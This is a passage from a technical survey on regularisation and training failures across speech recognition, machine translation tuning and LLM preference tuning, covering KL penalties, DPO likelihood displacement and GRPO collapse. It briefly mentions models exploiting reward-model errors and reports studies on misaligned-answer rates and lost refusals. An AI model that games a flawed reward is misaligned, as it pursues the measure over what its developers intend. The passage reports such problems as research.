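A neural network has no direct equivalent of a rare Gaussian, because each weight affects many sounds. When speech researchers moved to networks, they therefore went back to mixing whole objectives. *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training* describes a typical symptom of over-training in networks: the sequence-level criterion keeps improving while the network's accuracy on individual slices of sound, or frames, falls sharply. The remedy, frame smoothing, minimises

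(1 − H) × cross-entropy loss + H × sequence-level loss

Values of H from 4/5 to 10/11 often work well, which weights the sequence-level loss four to ten times as heavily as cross-entropy. On telephone speech, frame smoothing lowered the error rate by 0.6 points, a 4% relative reduction. It also made the result less sensitive to the learning rate, though the chapter still recommends a low learning rate, similar to the one at the end of cross-entropy training.

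Sparse lattices are one likely cause of over-training. A state that is missing from both the lattice and the correct transcript at a given moment gets no gradient from the sequence-level loss, whereas cross-entropy compares the correct state with every state in the network. Su and colleagues prevented "runaway" models either by frame smoothing or by adding missing silences to the lattices, which supports this explanation. The chapter also suggests that a training set is less representative of sequences than of frames, because there are far more possible sequences.

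According to the same chapter, the usual L1 and L2 penalties on large weights do not help, presumably because they pull the weights towards zero, and a network with all its weights at zero cannot recognise speech. Liao, at Google, adapted recognisers to individual speakers using an L2 penalty on the distance from the original network's weights. Small networks improved significantly, but the largest gained little from adaptation.

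Frame smoothing later proved useful for speeding up training too. In *Annealed f-Smoothing as a Mechanism to Speed up Neural Network Training*, Sainath, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) tried different ways of mixing the two losses and reduced the number of training steps by up to 25%, with almost no drop in accuracy.

Lattice-free MMI posed a different problem, because it started from a random network and so had no trained model to stay close to. Povey and colleagues limited overfitting in three ways:

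- They gave the network a second output layer, with its own final hidden layer, and trained it with cross-entropy at a weight of 0.1. The two outputs shared the lower layers, and the extra parts could be discarded after training.
- They penalised the squared values of the main output. These values act as log-scores, so the penalty discourages extreme ones.
- They used a "leaky" hidden Markov model, which could jump from any state to any other with a small probability, so that it gradually forgot earlier context.

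The table shows word error rates on telephone speech with each combination.

| Regularisers | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 16.8% |
| Leaky model | 16.4% |
| Cross-entropy layer | 15.9% |
| Output penalty | 15.9% |
| Output penalty and leaky model | 15.8% |
| Cross-entropy layer and leaky model | 15.7% |
| Cross-entropy layer and output penalty | 15.7% |
| All three | 15.6% |

The gains from the three regularisers overlap a lot, although Povey and colleagues described them as largely additive. The separate gains add up to 2.2 points, but using all three together gains only 1.2. Either the cross-entropy layer or the output penalty alone gave three-quarters of that combined gain. Without any regulariser, the error rate was about the same as the 16.9% that the older two-stage training had achieved with a different network. Regularisation therefore accounts for much of the new method's advantage.

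Researchers who train end-to-end recognisers to minimise expected word errors still commonly keep a small cross-entropy term in the loss to stabilise training.

### Penalties on changes in the output

Speech researchers also penalised changes in a network's output before language-model developers did. *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2013) adapted large networks to new speakers and tasks with little data, using a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty to keep the adapted network's state probabilities close to the original's. The adapted networks made 2 to 30% fewer errors than the originals, depending on the task and the amount of data.

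Yu and colleagues showed that this penalty is equivalent to changing the training targets. Ordinary cross-entropy has a target of 1 for the correct state and 0 for the others. With the penalty, each state's target becomes a weighted average of that 1 or 0 and the probability the original network gives the state. If the original network's probability has a weight of 0.25 in the average and is 0.6 for the correct state, that state's new target is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90.

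*Regularized sequence-level deep neural network model adaptation* (Huang and Gong, 2015) combined MMI with a KL penalty. This is a close precedent for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which also pairs a sequence-level objective with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With 25 utterances from a speaker, the method reduced errors by 13.7%, compared with 11.9% for cross-entropy adaptation with a KL penalty. With 100 utterances, the reductions were 23.2% and 20.2%. Huang and Gong called regularisation critical for both methods.

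In RLHF, the penalty also protects against errors in the reward model, a problem that speech researchers mostly did not face. MPE measures accuracy against a human transcript, so its over-training came largely from having too little speech data. A reward model can be wrong even with unlimited prompts, and a language model that maximises only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The reward usually arrives at the end of an answer, while the software spreads the penalty over the tokens.

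The two penalties also measure distance in opposite directions. The equivalence with changed targets requires an average over the original model's probabilities, while RLHF's penalty averages over the current model's. Suppose training moves the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The RLHF divergence is then 0.60, and the divergence averaged over the original model is 1.28. If B and C fall further to 0.0001 each, the RLHF divergence rises only to 0.69, while the other reaches 3.58. RLHF's penalty therefore does little to stop a model from dropping answers it used to give, as long as it concentrates on answers that were also likely under the original model.

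### Likelihood terms in preference tuning

OpenAI's team used a KL penalty to train InstructGPT, but the model still lost some of GPT-3's ability on public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. They therefore added a pretraining term, γ × log P(x), where x is text from the original training data and γ is the term's weight. A suitable γ reversed the declines on two reading-comprehension benchmarks while reducing the reward only slightly. A stronger KL penalty lowered the reward significantly and never fully restored the scores. Measuring the penalty relative to GPT-3 instead of the fine-tuned model gave similar results. The final InstructGPT models, which were trained with the pretraining term, still scored below GPT-3 on both benchmarks and on translation.

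The pretraining term probably worked better because it covered text that the KL penalty did not. RLHF calculates the penalty only on answers to its training prompts, so the penalty does not directly limit how the model changes on other text. Like frame smoothing, the pretraining term mixes likelihood training into the later stage. But frame smoothing uses the correct transcripts of the same recordings, while the pretraining term uses unrelated text that contains no information about which answers are good.

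Other methods do apply likelihood training to good answers. According to Liu and colleagues, SLiC-HF takes the good answer either from the supervised fine-tuning data or from the starting model's top-ranked candidates. RRHF uses the candidate with the highest reward.

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) starts from a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the distribution of preferred answers. The only term in that divergence that depends on the model is the negative log-likelihood of those answers, so minimizing the penalty is the same as likelihood training on them. A likelihood term can therefore be seen as a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a set of answers instead of to an older model. Iterative reasoning preference optimization, which builds pairs of correct and incorrect answers in each round, adds a likelihood term on the correct answers to the loss of direct preference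 optimization (DPO). This term also counters the drop in the probability of preferred answers that DPO can cause.

The usefulness of a likelihood term is limited by the quality of the answers it trains on, and the preferred answer in a pair may itself be poor. The term also doesn't guarantee stability. CPO includes one, but still made the translation model worse when the human translation was always preferred.

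### Moving starting models

DPO limits drift by including the starting model in its loss. Liu and colleagues describe several methods that replace this model during training. One, by Gorbatovski and colleagues, periodically replaces it with the current model, because answers tend to get worse as a model moves away from a fixed starting point. Two others, sDPO and Curri-DPO, divide the preference data into stages and use the model from each stage as the starting model for the next.

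Resetting the reference model to the current model is much like smoothing towards the previous round in boosted MMI. It limits how far the model can move in each stage, but not in total. A reset also restores the gradient on pairs that the model has already learned to order, because every answer's DPO score returns to zero.

Some methods leave the starting model out of the loss. SimPO, for example, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which the original DPO consistently outperformed two variants without a starting model. The same study found that a strong, well-matched starting model could significantly improve DPO, much as the choice of the prior's centre matters in I-smoothing.

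All these remedies hold the model back, but they limit different things.

| What the remedy limits | Speech recognition | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Movement in one round or stage | The constant D, low learning rates, smoothing towards the previous round | Clipped updates, moving starting models |
| Distance of the parameters | I-smoothing, L2 penalty from the original weights | — |
| Change in output probabilities | KL penalty in adaptation | KL penalty in RLHF, the starting model in DPO |
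| Loss of likelihood on chosen text | Interpolation, frame smoothing, cross-entropy layer | Pretraining term, likelihood terms in SLiC-HF and CPO |

The clipped updates are part of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm that keeps each new version of the model close to the previous one. I-smoothing could appear in two rows because it both limits the parameters and takes its centre from the likelihood of the correct transcripts.

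Limiting how far the parameters could move suited Gaussian models, because moving a mean predictably changes the scores of nearby sounds. In a large network, the size of a change in the weights can be a poor guide to how much the outputs change. Penalising changes in the output is therefore a more direct choice for language models. Speech researchers still study both approaches. *Continual learning using lattice-free MMI for speech recognition* tests methods that preserve either weights or outputs as a recogniser learns new accents and speaking styles.

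### Recent evidence on the KL penalty

RLHF with a learned reward model still typically includes a KL penalty, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The case for the penalty is less clear in reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and developers can set the penalty's weight, β, to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then doesn't refer to the original model, which leaves the model vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities learned earlier. This argument is based on the formula and does not show how much a model forgets in practice.

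Checkers also make mistakes, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the effects. Without a KL penalty, the model eventually puts all its probability on correct answers if the checker is informative enough, or on wrong answers if the checker's errors favour them. Any positive penalty weight β prevents total collapse, but a very small one may make little practical difference.

The formula for RLHF's best possible model shows why. Suppose the starting model is wrong 20% of the time and a faulty checker gives every wrong answer 0.1 more reward, on average, than every right one. The model that maximizes the objective is then wrong 40% of the time with β = 0.1, 97% with β = 0.02 and 99.98% with β = 0.01.

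Experiments with small penalties have found limited benefits. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares penalty weights of β = 0 and β = 0.005 for rewards that come from the model itself, such as its confidence. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty moderately slowed the collapse. When the reward was confidence, answers at the end of training were longer and more varied with the penalty than without it. Models can easily exploit these rewards, so the results may have little bearing on training with a reliable checker.

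*ARMOR* (2026) reports that a KL penalty in the usual direction was not enough to make training both stable and effective, even when the starting model was the best model so far. The model could still collapse onto a few shortcuts to which the starting model already gave some probability, which is the weakness in the A, B and C example. A very strong penalty, with β = 1, suppressed useful exploration along with the harmful changes. As a remedy, *ARMOR* supplements the penalty with "anchor samples" from outside the current model to help hold the model in place.

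*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) quantifies the downside of a strong penalty. The experiments used supervised training on another model's outputs, not preference tuning, and measured how often the trained model gave misaligned answers. They compared KL penalties of different strengths with "corridor regularization", which penalises movement along one internal direction associated with the unwanted trait, but only outside a tolerated band. Accuracy changes are relative to training without either penalty.

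| Penalty | Misaligned answers | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KL, strength 0.5 | 26.3% | −0.7 points |
| KL, strength 1 | 20.1% | −3.5 points |
| KL, strength 2 | 9.9% | −8.8 points |
| KL, strength 5 | 3.6% | −12.3 points |
| Corridor | 6.5% | 0.0 points |

The KL penalty penalizes every change in the output, including those that make the model better at its task. The corridor avoided that drawback here, although its misalignment rate varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. It also requires developers to know in advance which trait to monitor, whereas a KL penalty requires only a copy of the old model.

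## What happens when training pushes wrong answers down

A smoothing term or a KL penalty limits the whole update. But some of the worst failures in speech recognition, translation and preference tuning came from only the half that lowers the probability of wrong answers.

A correct answer's probability cannot exceed 1, and the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as it gets close, but a wrong answer's log-probability has no lower limit. Cutting a probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 changes the logarithm as much as raising it from 0.01 to 1. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that ordinary training minimises a well-defined loss and has known convergence guarantees, while many methods lower an answer's probability by simply reversing the sign of the update.

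Lowering the probability of a wrong answer also raises the total probability of the other answers. A network computes a raw score for every possible next word and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. One step of training against a word lowers its raw score by η × (1 − its probability), where η is the step size. The same step raises the raw score of every other word by η × that word's probability, so the words that were already likely gain most. The table shows invented probabilities for the capital of Australia before and after one such step with η = 1.

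| Next word | Before | After lowering "Perth" | After lowering "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Canberra | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Perth | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Lowering the probability of the wrong answer "Sydney" makes the right answer, "Canberra", more likely, but lowering "Perth", which is also wrong, makes "Canberra" less likely because "Sydney" gains almost three times as much probability as "Perth" loses. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They prove for simple classifiers that the most likely of the other outputs always gains probability. The rest tend to lose it, especially when the lowered output was already improbable.

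### Missing references and run-away silence

In maximum mutual information (MMI) training, the push on the correct state normally shrinks once the model is confident, because the state's numerator and denominator statistics nearly cancel. If the correct state is missing from the lattice, its denominator statistic is 0, so it gets the full push of +1, and the states in the lattice get pushes that add up to −1. Cross-entropy would give a correct state with a probability of 0.99 a push of only 0.01. The missing state gets a push of 1 in every round, because training doesn't add its path to the stored lattice.

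This happens most with silence. Pauses are common in the aligned transcripts, but the lattices often leave them out, so training keeps raising the scores for silence and lowering those for speech sounds. *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training* calls the result run-away silence. With each pass through the data, the recogniser labels more of the recording as silence and deletes more words.

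Veselý and colleagues noticed the problem when they saw odd gradients in utterances whose lattices lacked the reference. The gaps were mostly local, with 78% of the affected frames in stretches shorter than half a second. The search may have missed the right path, the recording may have fitted the model poorly, or the transcript may have been wrong. They thought adding the reference to the lattice was reasonable only for search errors. They ignored all the affected frames, which made up 2.5% of the training data.

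Without this "frame rejection", MMI began to overfit after two passes through 110 hours of speech, but with it training was still stable after eight passes. Nearly all of the reduction in errors was on the CallHome recordings, which differ more from the training data than the rest of the test set does.

Su and colleagues instead restored the missing paths by adding an artificial silence path alongside the words in the lattice. In a test on 300 hours of speech with a fairly high learning rate, training without special treatment of silence overfitted badly in the first pass. With the added path, the error rate fell sharply in the first pass and stayed fairly steady afterwards. The textbook chapter reports a belief that adding paths works better than dropping frames, but it gives no direct comparison.

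As with other over-training of networks, the warning sign is a sequence-level criterion that keeps improving while accuracy on single frames collapses.

Run-away silence can also occur when no paths are missing. In *Comparison of Lattice-Free and Lattice-Based Sequence Discriminative Training Criteria for LVCSR* (2019), Michel, Schlüter and Ney trained recognisers with a sum over every word sequence, so no path could be missing. Silence still took over when they scaled down the acoustic scores in the way that suits lattices. With a scale of 0.1, the word error rate on telephone speech was 26.0%, compared with 14.2% without scaling and 14.4% before sequence-level training. When they used lattices, the proportion of silence stayed constant. They argue that silence tends to dominate unless something fixes where words begin and end, as lattices do.

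### Monsters in translation tuning

In translation, the problem was instead that some wrong answers were too bad to be useful. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013), in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, tuned an Arabic–English system on the longer half of their tuning sentences. Pairwise ranking optimization (PRO) reached 44.70 BLEU on the test set, compared with 47.53 for minimum error rate training (MERT) and 47.80 for MIRA. The cause was what they called monsters, rejected translations that were several times as long as the reference and almost entirely wrong. The table shows the average pair that PRO trained on in one run, with BLEU+1 scores multiplied by 100.

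| Round | Words, better translation | Words, worse translation | BLEU+1, better | BLEU+1, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2 | 44.6 | 52.5 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 46.4 | 70.5 | 52.8 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 46.4 | 261.0 | 52.4 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 47.9 | 229.0 | 52.2 | 2.8 |

In the first round, the better translations happened to be slightly longer than the worse ones. PRO learned too strong a preference for length, so the next n-best lists contained rambling translations. PRO did not recover by learning that rambling is bad, because it keeps old candidates in its pool and picks the pairs with the widest quality gaps. Those pairs nearly always match a decent translation with a very bad, rambling one. The rambling translations therefore filled the training set in every later round, and the weights jumped around without settling.

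The system learns very little about translation from such pairs. PRO moves the weights along the difference between the two candidates' features, and *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the same rule for direct preference optimization (DPO) in a model whose scores are linear in the features. When one candidate has 46 words and the other 261, much of that difference is likely to be length. The system would have learned more about word choice from two candidates of similar length.

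Nakov and colleagues tested whether PRO's sentence-level objective caused the problem by swapping the objectives of PRO and MIRA. MIRA scored 47.59 with PRO's objective, almost as high as before, while PRO fell to 21.35 with MIRA's. Correcting PRO's known length bias did not remove the monsters either. The likely cause was therefore the selection of pairs, and changing it solved the problem.

| Change to PRO's selection | BLEU, tuned on long sentences | Standard deviation over three runs | BLEU, tuned on all sentences |
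|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.70 | 0.27 | 47.80 |
| Lengths differ by at most 5 words | 48.09 | 0.02 | 47.73 |
| BLEU+1 differs by at most 10 points | 47.94 | 0.17 | 47.77 |
| No BLEU+1 outliers beyond 2 standard deviations | 48.05 | 0.12 | 47.47 |
| No BLEU+1 outliers beyond 3 standard deviations | 47.12 | 1.35 | 47.53 |
| Random pairs instead of widest gaps | 47.87 | 0.15 | 47.59 |

Nakov and colleagues recommended the limit on length difference as a default because it gave the best score on long sentences and barely lowered the score on the full set. The looser outlier filter let monsters through. An outlier filter also stops working when monsters are too common to be outliers.

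### How DPO can lower the answer people preferred

DPO's loss depends only on how much the odds of the preferred answer (y⁺) over the rejected one (y⁻) have changed since the start of training. Suppose the preferred answer's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the rejected one's from 0.2 to 0.002. The preferred answer is now 4 times less likely and the rejected one 100 times less likely, so the odds have improved by a factor of 25. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55, even though the two answers together have lost about half of all the probability. The loss doesn't depend on which other answers received that probability.

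Whether this happens depends on how the two answers share the network's parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out the effect of one small step. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability with respect to the parameters, and g⁻ the same for the rejected answer. DPO moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, so that, up to a common positive factor,

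change in log P(y⁺) ≈ ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

change in log P(y⁻) ≈ g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²

The gap between the two changes is ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative, so a small enough step improves the margin. The preferred answer falls whenever g⁺ · g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². For example, if g⁺ = (2, 1) and g⁻ = (3, 2), the preferred answer changes by 5 − 8 = −3 and the rejected one by 8 − 13 = −5. If the preferred answer has the larger gradient, both can rise, which is a problem when the aim is to suppress the rejected answer. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer had the larger gradient, and then both fell.

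The squeezing effect can add to this in longer answers. The pushes on the two answers cancel over any opening words they share. At the first word where they differ, training raises one word and lowers another in the same distribution, and the squeezing terms cancel too. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, so the rest of the rejected answer gets a downward push with no matching upward push in the same context, as "Perth" did.

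### Where the probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". To study it in a simple case, they trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

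| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

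The size of the drop does not reliably indicate how harmful it is. The largest drop in the table only moved probability from "Yes" to other spellings of the same word, while some smaller drops moved it to the opposite answer.

DPO does not always make a preferred one-token answer more likely, because the raw scores of words cannot move independently. A language model computes each score by taking the dot product of a vector for the word and a vector for the context. Training moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, the first representing negation, and that "No" (preferred) is (3, 1), "Never" (rejected) is (4, 0) and "Yes" is (−3, 1). The direction is then (3, 1) − (4, 0) = (−1, 1), and adding it to the context vector changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +4. "No" gains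 on "Never" as intended, but the scores of both fall while the score of "Yes" rises. This happens because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, and subtracting one vector from the other leaves a direction that points away from negation.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES), from the network's internal representations of the two answers. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. Training on groups with higher scores always lowered the probability of the preferred answers more, while training on groups with low scores raised it. Edit distance did not predict displacement in these tests, although Pal and colleagues had suggested earlier in 2024 that pairs differing by only a few edits cause it.

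The same team then used DPO to train two chat models, solely to make them refuse unsafe requests, on pairs of answers that each model had generated. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal over another. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on test prompts.

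Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a likelihood term also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Filtering still worked when up to 15% of the pairs were kept, but that discards most of the data. This dataset also had unusually many near-duplicates. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many studies, so displacement may often be harmless there.

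Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 ordinary preference pairs to find where the missing probability went. They tracked many kinds of answer, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected answers, and all of these became less likely during DPO. The sequence formed by taking the model's most likely next token at each position of the preferred answer became more likely. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. This sequence need not be a good answer, and the shift of probability towards it may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference tuning.

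Their remedy was to fine-tune the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable when DPO began to lower their probability. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with the usual pipeline, whether ChatGPT or Claude was the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude.

Some of the drop may be unavoidable. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument by Rafailov and colleagues based on the average of log [P(y)/P₀(y)], where P₀ is the starting model. Over answers sampled from the starting model, this average is minus a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. If supervised fine-tuning has already taught the model the preferred answers, they resemble such samples, and almost any change to the model will lower their log-probability on average. This cannot be the whole explanation,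 because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning.

### Displacement in a model's own answers

Training on answers the model has just generated does not always avoid the trouble, as it should if improbable rejected answers are the cause. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and raises or lowers the probability of each one according to how its reward compares with the group's average. On mathematics problems, a single GRPO update sometimes left the correct answers barely more likely, or even less likely, than before.

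Correct answers tended to gain the least probability on questions where the wrong answers were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. GRPO lowers the probability of every token in a wrong answer equally, including correct steps that also occur in the correct answers. Removing all downward pushes made the correct answers gain much more probability, several times more for some questions. But the model then scored 1.3% lower on average than with ordinary GRPO, so wrong answers do carry useful information. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens that most held back the correct answers gave better results than GRPO.

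The problem can grow until training collapses. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions by calling a search engine. At first the reward rose while the probability of correct answers stayed flat. From about step 60 to step 120, that probability fell slowly while the reward kept rising and the gradients looked normal. Then the probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training failed. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a search that found the right documents, so GRPO was regularly penalizing good searches. As answers became less likely, each downward push had more effect, which made them less likely still.

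Training stabilised with a penalty that applied only when an action lost probability, and only to the tokens responsible. Compared with plain GRPO, average scores were 45% higher for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% higher for a 7-billion-parameter model. These gains include the benefit of avoiding collapse, so they probably overstate what the penalty would add to a run that was already stable.

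### Which failures share a cause

Displacement in DPO and over-training on sparse lattices share a cause. Both objectives compare the correct answer with only a partial list of competitors, so outputs missing from the list can gain probability without penalty. A DPO pair is like a lattice with two paths. If MMI summed over every hypothesis, its criterion would be the log-probability of the reference and could not improve while that probability fell. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly attributes displacement to a loss that cannot fully account for answers outside the data. Developers can watch for displacement by tracking the log-probability of the preferred answer, as speech researchers tracked frame accuracy to detect over-training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that this log-probability also drops on test data.

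The fix for silence worked because Su and colleagues knew which path was missing. It does not carry over to preference tuning, because nobody can add every absent answer to a preference pair. Some recent work changes DPO's penalty instead. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) considers penalties that are a function of t, the ratio of an answer's current probability to its starting probability. To resist displacement, the function must have its minimum at t = 1 or above. The usual KL penalty uses t log t, which has its minimum at about 0.37, so it does not meet this condition. A new loss that does meet it reduced displacement in experiments, mainly on one model and one dataset. The paper proves only that the condition is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

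Run-away silence has a further cause that DPO lacks, which is that the reference can be missing from the hypotheses. The push on a missing reference never fades, whereas DPO's loss always includes the preferred answer and its push fades as the margin grows. The collapse of search agents trained with GRPO looks more like run-away silence on the surface, because both reinforce themselves while the training measure still looks healthy. But GRPO's collapse started when training pushed down good steps inside wrong answers. MMI largely avoids that problem because all hypotheses are aligned in time to the same recording, so the upward and downward pushes cancel wherever a wrong hypothesis agrees with the reference. Two chains of reasoning have no such shared timing, and the token-level penalties are meant to recover that cancellation another way.

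PRO's monsters resemble the squeezing effect only in that a very bad negative caused the harm. PRO's scores are weighted sums, which don't have to add up to a fixed total as probabilities do. The monsters were also the system's own output, and they stayed in the pool long after it had stopped producing them. They are more like the "easy negatives" in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text. The model already ranks these answers lower, but DPO's weighting often doesn't reduce their effect on training enough.

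PRO and DPO therefore need opposite filters. Nakov and colleagues had to remove pairs that were too different for PRO, while Razin and colleagues removed pairs that were too similar for DPO. PRO already discarded pairs with close BLEU+1 scores, but only because their labels are unreliable. In translation experiments by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, rejected answers at about 90% of the model's normal quality worked best, which also suggests aiming for a moderate difference within pairs.

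However, filtering out close pairs can remove the finest distinctions from the training data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping these pairs and changing how the model trains on them. Its method introduces pairs in a planned order, and on one standard dataset it beat two versions of DPO that add terms to counter displacement. The choice matters most where few answers are correct, as in mathematics and reasoning, because probability that leaves a correct answer has few other correct answers to move to. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies have found DPO tends to harm performance in these areas.

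## Outputs that become too short or too long

Run-away silence deletes words and overly long negatives can derail PRO, but output length can also drift when training otherwise goes well. The cause may be a scoring formula that favours one length, the normalisation of the training loss (whether it is divided by output length), or a preference for longer outputs among the people who judge them. All three produce the same change in average word count, but they need different remedies.

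### How BLEU+1 favours missing words

PRO scores each sentence with BLEU+1, which adds one to both the number of matches and the number of word sequences in each of BLEU's four fractions but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, identified this mismatch as one reason PRO's translations were too short.

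Suppose the reference is "the talks will resume on monday". One candidate is "the talks will restart on monday", a good translation with one unmatched word. The other is "the talks will on monday", which has no main verb. Both match the reference in five single words, three pairs and one triple, so the complete candidate gains no matches from its extra word.

| | With the verb | Without the verb |
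|---|---|---|
| Words | 6 | 5 |
| Precision part of BLEU+1 | 0.489 | 0.604 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.819 |
| BLEU+1 | 0.489 | **0.495** |
| Brevity penalty if the reference had 7 words | 0.846 | 0.670 |
| BLEU+1 with that penalty | **0.414** | 0.405 |

BLEU+1 gives the broken sentence the higher score. Adding one to every count amounts to assuming that the reference has one more word and that the candidate matches it. If the brevity penalty also counts a seventh reference word, the complete sentence scores higher.

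PRO would discard this pair because the gap is well below its threshold of 0.05, but the same bias affects other pairs. It is mainly a problem with short sentences, because leaving the extra word out of the penalty multiplies the score of any candidate no longer than the reference by e^(1/c), where c is the candidate's length. A five-word candidate therefore gains 3.4% over a six-word one, but a 29-word candidate gains only 0.1% over a 30-word one.

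Scoring sentences separately causes length problems even without the smoothing. Suppose two references have ten words each and the translations have nine and eleven. BLEU computed over both sentences applies no brevity penalty, because the total lengths are equal. When each sentence is scored separately, the nine-word translation is penalized, and the extra word in the other translation does not offset the penalty. Tuning on these scores therefore does little to encourage translations longer than their references.

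Nakov and colleagues tested these explanations on two Arabic–English datasets. NIST has four references per sentence, and IWSLT, a set of recorded talks, has one. They also ran IWSLT with the tuning and test sets swapped. The table shows translation length divided by reference length on the tuning data.

| Tuning method and score | NIST | IWSLT | IWSLT, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
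| MIRA, BLEU+1 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |
| PRO, corpus-level BLEU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRA, corpus-level BLEU | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| MERT, corpus-level BLEU | 0.997 | 1.005 | 1.003 |

The corpus-level version of PRO added each candidate's counts to a running total from other translations and scored the total, which gave exactly the right length. MIRA, which normally has no length problem, also produced short translations when tuned with BLEU+1, so the score caused most of the shortening. MIRA's translations were not as short as PRO's, though, so PRO's own procedure probably also contributed.

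PRO had optimized its objective well. On the NIST tuning data, its translations averaged 46.20 sentence-level BLEU with BLEU+1 and 45.83 with the corpus-level score. BLEU for the whole set was lower with BLEU+1, at 45.65 against 45.83.

Correcting the length improved test scores less reliably. The next table gives the change in test BLEU relative to ordinary PRO.

| Change to the score | NIST | IWSLT | IWSLT, swapped |
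|---|---|---|---|
| Extra word in the brevity penalty too | +0.20 | +0.04 | +0.65 |
| Bonus for long outputs, adjusted reference lengths | +0.37 | −0.92 | −0.36 |
| Corpus-level BLEU | +0.14 | −0.14 | +0.29 |

The largest gains, 0.65 on IWSLT and 0.37 on NIST, came from different fixes. The best fix for NIST made the IWSLT translations too long. Nakov and colleagues therefore recommended trying several fixes and keeping the one whose length ratio on the tuning data is closest to 1. Among their modified versions of BLEU+1, following this rule would have gained 0.37 on NIST and 0.62 on the swapped data, but nothing on IWSLT in its original order.

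### Length learned from the tuning data

An output length that is right for the tuning data may be wrong for new text, because some translators use more words than others. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015), in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, measured this as verbosity, the number of words in the reference divided by the number in the source. They tuned Arabic–English and Spanish–English systems on sets of short, medium and long sentences, then compared the verbosity of the output with that of the references.

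The correlation was 0.98 for MERT, which in effect learned a fixed number of output words per source word and applied it to new text. For PRO, the correlation was only 0.44, and the output also depended on the length of the source sentences. It was slightly shorter than the references after tuning on short sentences and became progressively longer after tuning on longer ones. The e^(1/c) factor would produce this pattern, since it favours short output most when sentences are short.

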